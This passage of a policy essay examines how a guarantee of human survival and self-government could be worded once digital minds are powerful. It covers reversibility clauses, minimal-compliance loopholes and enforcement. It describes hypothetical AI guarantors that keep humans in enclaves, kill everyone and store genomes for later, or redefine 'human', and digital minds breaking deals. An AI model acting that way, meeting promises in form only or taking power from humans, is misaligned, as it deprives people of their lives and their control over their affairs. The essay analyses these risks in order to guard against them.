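Reversibility is arguably a better threshold than any percentage, because there is a real difference between a loss people can undo and one they can't, whereas a figure like 10% is arbitrary. Under this threshold, humans could delegate as much as they like as long as they can end the arrangement, and nobody would have to count minds to apply it. The IUCN also gives reversibility some weight. It allows a larger population decline before classifying a species as threatened if the causes are reversible, understood and over.

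But reversibility comes in degrees as well. Suppose digital minds run the power grid and humans can take back control. Doing so might cause an afternoon's blackout, a winter of hunger or a billion deaths. Almost everyone would call the first case reversible and the last not realistically so, but many cases fall in between. Drafters would still have to set limits, for example that humans must be able to resume control within a year without anyone going hungry. Those limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but people can at least see why each one matters.

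Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918. If only a permanent loss breached a guarantee, its beneficiaries could never be sure of a breach until they had lost the power to do anything about it. It would be safer to count the guarantee as breached unless someone can show that humans could still take control back. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend reporting a failure to recover by a given date as just that, rather than as a permanent loss. This suggests a clause people could check, under which the guarantee is breached if humans vote to resume a function and don't have it within a year.

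People could show that they are still able to take over by practising. A hospital tests its emergency generator by switching to it, and humans could take over a port, a court or part of the grid for a month. This would be costly, and competing firms would be tempted to skip it. A cheaper method is to make delegated powers expire. The law behind Britain's armed forces lapses unless Parliament approves its continuation every year and passes a new act every five years. Expiry helps against slow drift because power returns to Parliament if nobody acts. But Parliament renews the law routinely, which doesn't show whether the country could manage without the arrangement.

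It also matters which humans could reverse the arrangement. If a thousand owners held the off switches, nobody else could reverse it, so the guarantee would have to specify that an ordinary majority of humans could take back control. Even that wouldn't help people who had grown up with machines shaping all their opinions and never wanted control back. Regular practice might keep the idea alive, but testing whether people can take back control can't settle whether they would ever choose to.

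Reversibility alone doesn't protect people in every way that a percentage or a fixed amount does. A loss that humans could undo after 300 years would still ruin the lives of about a dozen generations. People could also go hungry while keeping the full right to take back control. So there is a case for adding a minimum of resources per person, and perhaps a fixed block of votes, and using reversibility as the test for everything that humans delegate.

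Digital minds would have a strong objection to a broad version. If "taking it back" included switching off the minds that had been in charge, humans could vote to switch off billions of them. That would be no more acceptable than giving digital minds the same power over humans. A fairer version would cover only authority over human affairs, so humans could dismiss digital judges and ministers but not delete them. The two populations would still need joint rules for anything they shared, such as the power grid.

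A guarantee of reversibility would also need a rule, which humans could not repeal, against permanently giving up the power to take back control. Without it, a majority could vote that power away, and later generations would inherit the result. Germany's constitution deals with a similar problem by forbidding any amendment that abolishes its basic democratic principles. Under such a rule, humans could hand over the running of the world for as long as they kept choosing to, but no generation could hand it over for good, even if it sincerely wanted to.

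## How a guarantee against extinction can be kept in form and fail in substance

Few promises that humanity will survive include a right to take back control. Under the extinction-only guarantee, the guarantor, meaning whoever has to keep the promise, promises only that some humans will always be alive. If *N*(*t*) is the number of living members of *Homo sapiens* at time *t*, the promise is that *N*(*t*) will be at least 1 at every *t* from now on.

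### The cheapest way to comply

The guarantor might be a state, a company or a society of digital minds. Even without disliking humans, it could keep the promise in form only if it had other uses for the land and energy they take up and looked for the least the promise obliges it to provide.

One living person would satisfy the guarantee today, but that person will die, so the guarantor needs a population that can have children, and backup populations in case of disaster. Suppose an isolated settlement of 10,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of dying out in any given century. If the guarantor keeps three settlements and their risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same century is one in a billion, and it can repopulate a lost settlement from the others. At 10,000 watts each, the 30,000 residents use 300 megawatts. Ten billion people would use more than 300,000 times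 as much. Real disasters often strike several places at once, so a careful guarantor might want thirty settlements on several planets, but the guarantee would still give it no reason to support billions of people.

A guarantor that was fond of humans would do much more than the guarantee requires, even if it had promised nothing, so the wording matters most when the guarantor would rather do less.

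### Five ways to keep humans in existence

The three settlements are a managed enclave. The residents might be healthy and well fed, and the species would keep most of its genes. But the world has about 7,000 languages, so 30,000 people would average only about four speakers for each. The managers would have to limit births, because a growing population needs more resources, and would probably stop people from leaving. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might preserve humans to show possible aliens, or their own later versions, that they are trustworthy. A small, well-run enclave might be enough for that.

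The guarantor could avoid using even the 300 megawatts by storing genomes and promising to rebuild humanity later. In another reply in the same discussion, a commenter describes how a superintelligence unwilling to devote many resources to humans might do this. It would start from genetic data, have AIs pretend to be the first human society, and restore the culture from internet archives. The commenter accepts that this kills everyone now alive but says it preserves the future of humanity.

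The exact clause forbids wiping out humanity and rebuilding it later, because *N*(*t*), the number of living humans, falls to zero. A looser promise that humanity won't go *permanently* extinct doesn't clearly forbid it. Without a deadline, the guarantor could always say that the rebuilding will come later, and nobody could prove otherwise. The reply says the rebuilding would happen when humans are "no longer inconvenient", which might be never. If it did happen, the new people would have our genes and perhaps our songs, but they would learn their history from whoever wiped out the people before them.

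A comfortable population with no votes or assets loses much less, since the ten billion could keep their homes, families and music. On any given day this is probably the mildest of the five cases, but the promise doesn't set a level of comfort. A guarantor that halved everyone's rations would still be complying, and people would have nothing to withhold in response. After 1947 the rulers of India's princely states handed over their territories in return for yearly payments, which the new constitution guaranteed. In 1971, when the former rulers had no states left to bargain with, Parliament amended the constitution and ended the payments.

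Humanity could also dwindle through low birth rates, without anyone dying early. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Some countries would shrink much more steeply. China's population would drop from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow* (2024).

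The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author Norrick estimate that the population will peak sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. That is close to the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) uses that scenario to test energy forecasts.

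None of these figures is anywhere near extinction, but the projections stop in 2100, and a permanent guarantee has to hold after that. Fertility in Asia and the Pacific is now 1.8 children per woman, according to Philstar's *UN agency* (2026), and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. If the whole world stayed at 1.8, each generation would be six-sevenths the size of the one before, and ten billion people would become one million after about 60 generations, or 1,800 years. At 1.4 children it would take about 700 years. Fertility would probably change over such a long period, so these aren't forecasts. They do show that the population could shrink for centuries without anyone breaching the guarantee, which is broken only when the last person dies.

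A guarantor that wanted fewer humans could make family homes expensive, or offer companions that people preferred to partners. It would be hard to prove that it had done anything wrong, because people might simply want fewer children, in which case nobody has wronged them.

In the remaining case, the guarantor keeps the promise by changing the definition of "human". A legislature might first count uploaded people as human, which many would think fair. It might then include edited copies of them, and eventually AI systems trained on a family's letters and recordings. If the last biological human then died, the human count *N*(*t*) could still be in the billions.

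Legal protection can depend on who is counted. In 2001 an American federal judge struck down the protection of coho salmon on the Oregon coast because the government had left out hatchery fish that it had classed in the same population. Including the hatchery fish might have made the wild ones seem less in need of protection.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines the "future of humanity" broadly, but excludes sufficiently alien AIs unless humanity, on reflection, would endorse them as a good part of its future. This exclusion is a possible safeguard, but each addition changes who gets to endorse the next one. A definition limited to *Homo sapiens* avoids this problem, but it would exclude an uploaded grandmother whose family still talks to her every day.

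### How two real wordings would handle these cases

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Its brevity probably helped people with very different worries to sign it. The statement sets a priority, and a guarantee that copied the word "extinction" from it would be narrow, because it would rule out only extinction.

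In its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asks for the probability of a broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question.

| Case | Does "extinction" cover it? | Does the AI Impacts phrase cover it? |
|---|---|---|
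| Managed enclave | No | Almost certainly, if the residents can never leave or take charge |
| Stored genomes | Yes, unless only permanent extinction counts | Probably, though a guarantor could deny that the loss is permanent |
| Comfortable population without votes or assets | No | Only if losing power is "severe" when life is pleasant |
| Slow decline | Only when the last person dies | Not while the remaining people run their own affairs |
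| Redefinition of "human" | Not if the new definition stands | Unclear, though "species" suggests biological humans |

The broader phrase is an improvement because it covers the worst kinds of survival. But it leaves people to decide when losing power is similar to everyone dying. One survey respondent might include the comfortable future that Nesov calls permanent disempowerment and another might not, and their answers would go into the same median.

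"Of the human species" is also ambiguous. Under a human oligarchy, most humans would have no power, but the species arguably would. Nobody can observe whether a loss of power is "permanent." These gaps only make a survey's results harder to interpret, but if a guarantee used the same phrase, the argument over its meaning would start after humans had lost power, and the guarantor might be the only party able to settle it.

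### Repairs to the text

Drafters could add a statement of purpose, such as "so that humans can go on living freely and governing themselves". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to read a treaty in the light of its object and purpose, so the statement could count against the enclave. But it would also give whoever interprets the purpose power over the text. A court that can look past the wording to close a loophole can open one the same way, and after humans had weakened, the judges might not be on their side.

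A list of protected conditions, such as enough food and energy, the freedom to have children, and control of human affairs, would let people point to specific violations. But each item gives someone a reason not to sign, and people tend to read a list as complete. Alexander Hamilton made a similar objection to adding a bill of rights to the American Constitution, and the Ninth Amendment was meant to address it by providing that listing some rights doesn't deny others.

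A guarantee that set a minimum population would prevent a slow decline, but enforcing it might mean pressing women to have children they didn't want. According to Philstar, the UN Population Fund's 2026 report attributes population trends to individual choices and to whether people have the means to make them freely. A clause could protect those means instead of a number, but it would then have to allow humanity to shrink if people really preferred small families.

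Early-warning triggers would require action, such as an inquiry or a pause in creating new digital minds, before a loss was complete. They could be based on several quantities, but even a familiar one like fertility is hard to use. More than half of all countries are already below 2.1 children per woman, so a trigger at that level would already have gone off in most countries. IntelliNews puts global fertility at roughly the replacement level now, while the UN's central projection has the world crossing it two decades later. For the Philippines, the UN's 2026 figure is 1.9, but the country's own 2025 survey found 1.7. Governments have counted births for generations, but nobody has much practice at counting important decisions. A sensitive trigger would produce false alarms until people ignored it, and a less sensitive one might go off when humans were too weak to respond.

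Periodic review lets people fix mistakes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought suggests making deals about the future in stages too, perhaps covering only the resources people are likely to use within 20 years.

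It also points out that the new terms will favor a party that has become stronger by the time of the review, and that both sides may race for a better bargaining position beforehand. If humans' position kept weakening, each review would leave them with worse terms than the last. Keeping the old terms in force whenever a review fails would help, though the stronger party could still ignore them.

The most direct fix is to leave humans with some power to enforce the guarantee, such as control over part of the electricity supply for data centres. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that each stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from attacking. Humans could similarly insist that digital minds remain vulnerable to them. This would mainly burden the digital minds, who would live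 under a permanent threat from people who might be frightened, mistaken or cruel. A small group of humans could also seize the controls and use them against everyone else.

### The case for few words

Given these drawbacks, there is a good case for keeping the text short. Anyone can understand "some humans are alive", and inspectors can easily check it. Rivals who agree on little else can sign it, as the 2023 statement showed. A broad guarantee might take decades to negotiate, and until then there would be no guarantee against extinction, which is irreversible.

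A long text could also protect the wrong things. The American constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Without the date, the protection could have lasted much longer. People writing a permanent guarantee now presumably have moral blind spots too, likely including one about digital minds. If the guarantee reserved most of the solar system for humans, later generations might see it as an inherited privilege, as many Indians saw the princes' payments in 1971.

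In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue more broadly for relying on markets and democracy instead of trying to settle the far future in advance. They note that nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined a coal miner's counterpart working as an ultrasound technician. A permanent guarantee for workers from that time might have protected jobs in mines. Voters in a democracy only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know the best policy. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct errors becomes more valuable as the future becomes less predictable. They also see no clear reason why people who already have contracts, elections and laws would want a far stronger bargain that AI enforces indefinitely.

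They are less worried than Kulveit and colleagues about humans losing influence. They argue that the theory that oil wealth makes governments ignore their people is about states that live on money from abroad and need few citizens to collect it. If citizens owned the AI systems, the state would depend on their taxes, and citizens could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Elected leaders would still have to please a majority, and people who received large public payments would still be the economy's main customers.

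This is a good reply as long as humans are the owners and voters. Goldstein and Salib accept that politics could be very different depending on who owns AI, and they list the possibility that billions of AI agents own themselves. A state could then fund itself by taxing those agents and need human taxpayers much less.

For a world with AI voters, they suggest protections that go well beyond keeping some humans alive. The law might cap AIs' total share of the vote or limit how fast they reproduce, and many such rules would have to be in a constitution so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. So even people who distrust fixed outcomes may want to fix some procedures. That distinction seems sensible, because a guarantee that humans can vote on their own affairs leaves later generations free to correct the drafters' mistakes, while a guaranteed share of the planets doesn't.

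### The case for settling more, and early

The main argument against waiting is that humans may have less to bargain with later. In an example from Forethought, two great powers each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally.

If the odds are even, the gamble is worth as much to each side as a certain 100 units. An equal split would give each of them 5,000, so both should want it. More generally, a side with probability *p* of winning values its gamble at 10^(4*p*) units and won't accept less. If the two sides have 10,000 units to divide, this limits what the weaker side could get:

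| Stronger side's chance of winning | What its gamble is worth | Most the weaker side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 92 |

An equal split stops being possible when the stronger side's chance of winning passes about 92%. The same reasoning applies to a survival guarantee. Nobody now knows which people will control the most advanced AI, or whether any people will, so almost everyone has a selfish reason to want generous protection for those who lose power. A company that was 99.9% sure of winning would have hardly any such reason.

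The comparison is weaker for a bargain between humans and digital minds. Digital minds can't negotiate before they exist, so they would inherit terms that only humans had written. That puts humans in a strong position and gives reason to doubt that the terms would be fair.

Forethought accepts that early deals require people to make enormous decisions before they are wise enough to do so. We don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, partly because they may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought suggests tests of understanding, ways to void a deal that was clearly a mistake given what people knew at the time, and a cap on how much anyone can commit, such as 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. It ends up favouring some early deals with these safeguards, though it admits that none of the safeguards is foolproof.

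It might work well to cap the share of resources that a survival guarantee reserves for humans. If the guarantee reserved 10% of future resources, humans would have a thousand times the share they get in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, and later generations could allocate the other 90%.

It is probably best to treat the parts of a guarantee differently. Few people will regret a promise that some humans stay alive, so there is little harm in making it permanent. Human self-government should also be permanent, because people need it to correct everything else. Later generations are most likely to regret detailed lists and amounts, so these could expire, as the slave-trade clause did. But expiry would favour whoever was stronger by then, so if humans were losing ground, it might be better to keep a flawed list than to reopen it.

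### Who keeps the promise

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals. Drafting a deal more carefully does little to prevent this.

Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to describe the problem. In the model, the rich promise to share their wealth while the poor threaten to revolt. The poor expect the rich to break the promise once the threat fades, so they may revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because the rich can't easily take it back. The solution depends on the vote staying hard to revoke, and if machines did the policing and the work, revolt might no longer be a threat.

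Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might make dangerous weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, giving leaders more to fear. They add that AI agents might have their own quarrels with leaders and demand a share of the wealth. Neither point is very reassuring, because cheap weapons would also be available to people who wanted to destroy everyone, and AI agents who won a share for themselves would have no particular reason to pass it on to humans.

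Forethought's suggestions rely less on threats. Two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, and punish small breaches as they happened. Each side would have to be able to monitor and hurt the other, and marginalized humans could do neither. Each side could instead install AI systems that damaged its own assets if it broke the deal, or both could build a neutral force under AI control to enforce it. Humans could take part in that while they still understood the systems well enough to inspect them, but after that they would have to trust the inspection. Forethought is more hopeful than not that enforcement between great powers could work, but it concedes the mechanisms would be largely untested.

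The loyal supermajority of digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom propose might avoid this problem, since humans wouldn't need any power if the most powerful population were on their side. The loyal minds would also pass on their loyalty when they designed the next generation.

If upholding the guarantee slowed digital minds' growth even slightly, that could undermine it over time. Suppose 99.9% of digital minds uphold it, the other 0.1% don't, and upholding it slows a group's growth by one percentage point a year. The two groups would be the same size after about 700 years. To keep its majority, the group upholding the guarantee would have to limit how fast others could multiply, or check every new mind's values before it started running, for as long as the guarantee lasted.

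Shulman and Bostrom's larger worry is moral. They say the case for protecting humans would be stronger if the digital minds endorsed the arrangement, but they ask whether it is wrong to design minds to consent. Parents pass on values through teaching and argument, which a child can dispute. Most people would be much less comfortable with parents who edited an embryo so that their child would always support them, because this bypasses the child's own reasoning.

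Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind has no natural default and needn't feel any inner conflict, which seems a fair answer to the worry that the minds would suffer. It does less to show that the minds' consent justifies the arrangement. If I build someone to agree with me, their agreement is no evidence that my terms are fair, because they would have agreed to unfair terms just as readily. Shulman and Bostrom mostly defend the arrangement as a sensible compromise when people are unsure what is right. Engineered consent adds little to that defense and can't make up for any weakness in it.

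Some of Goldstein and Salib's ideas for elections would work against a loyal majority. They suggest that AIs built to do a particular person's bidding might not get a vote, because it would only duplicate that person's. They also suggest the law might require random variation in the political views of new AIs. That would stop anyone from manufacturing an electorate, including humans trying to protect themselves.

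The designers would also have to decide what these minds should be loyal to. Minds that cared only about the wording of an extinction-only guarantee might run the enclave and see nothing wrong with it. Minds that cared about human welfare wouldn't let anyone go hungry, but they might still decide that people were safest making no dangerous decisions. Humans would keep their self-government only if the minds were willing to let them make bad choices about their own affairs.

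Makers could start digital minds off with respect for human choices, explain the reasons for it, and leave them free to argue and change their views. That would be closer to how people raise children, and the minds' agreement would count for more if it survived a long argument. But they might end up disagreeing, and by then humans would have no way to hold them to the promise.
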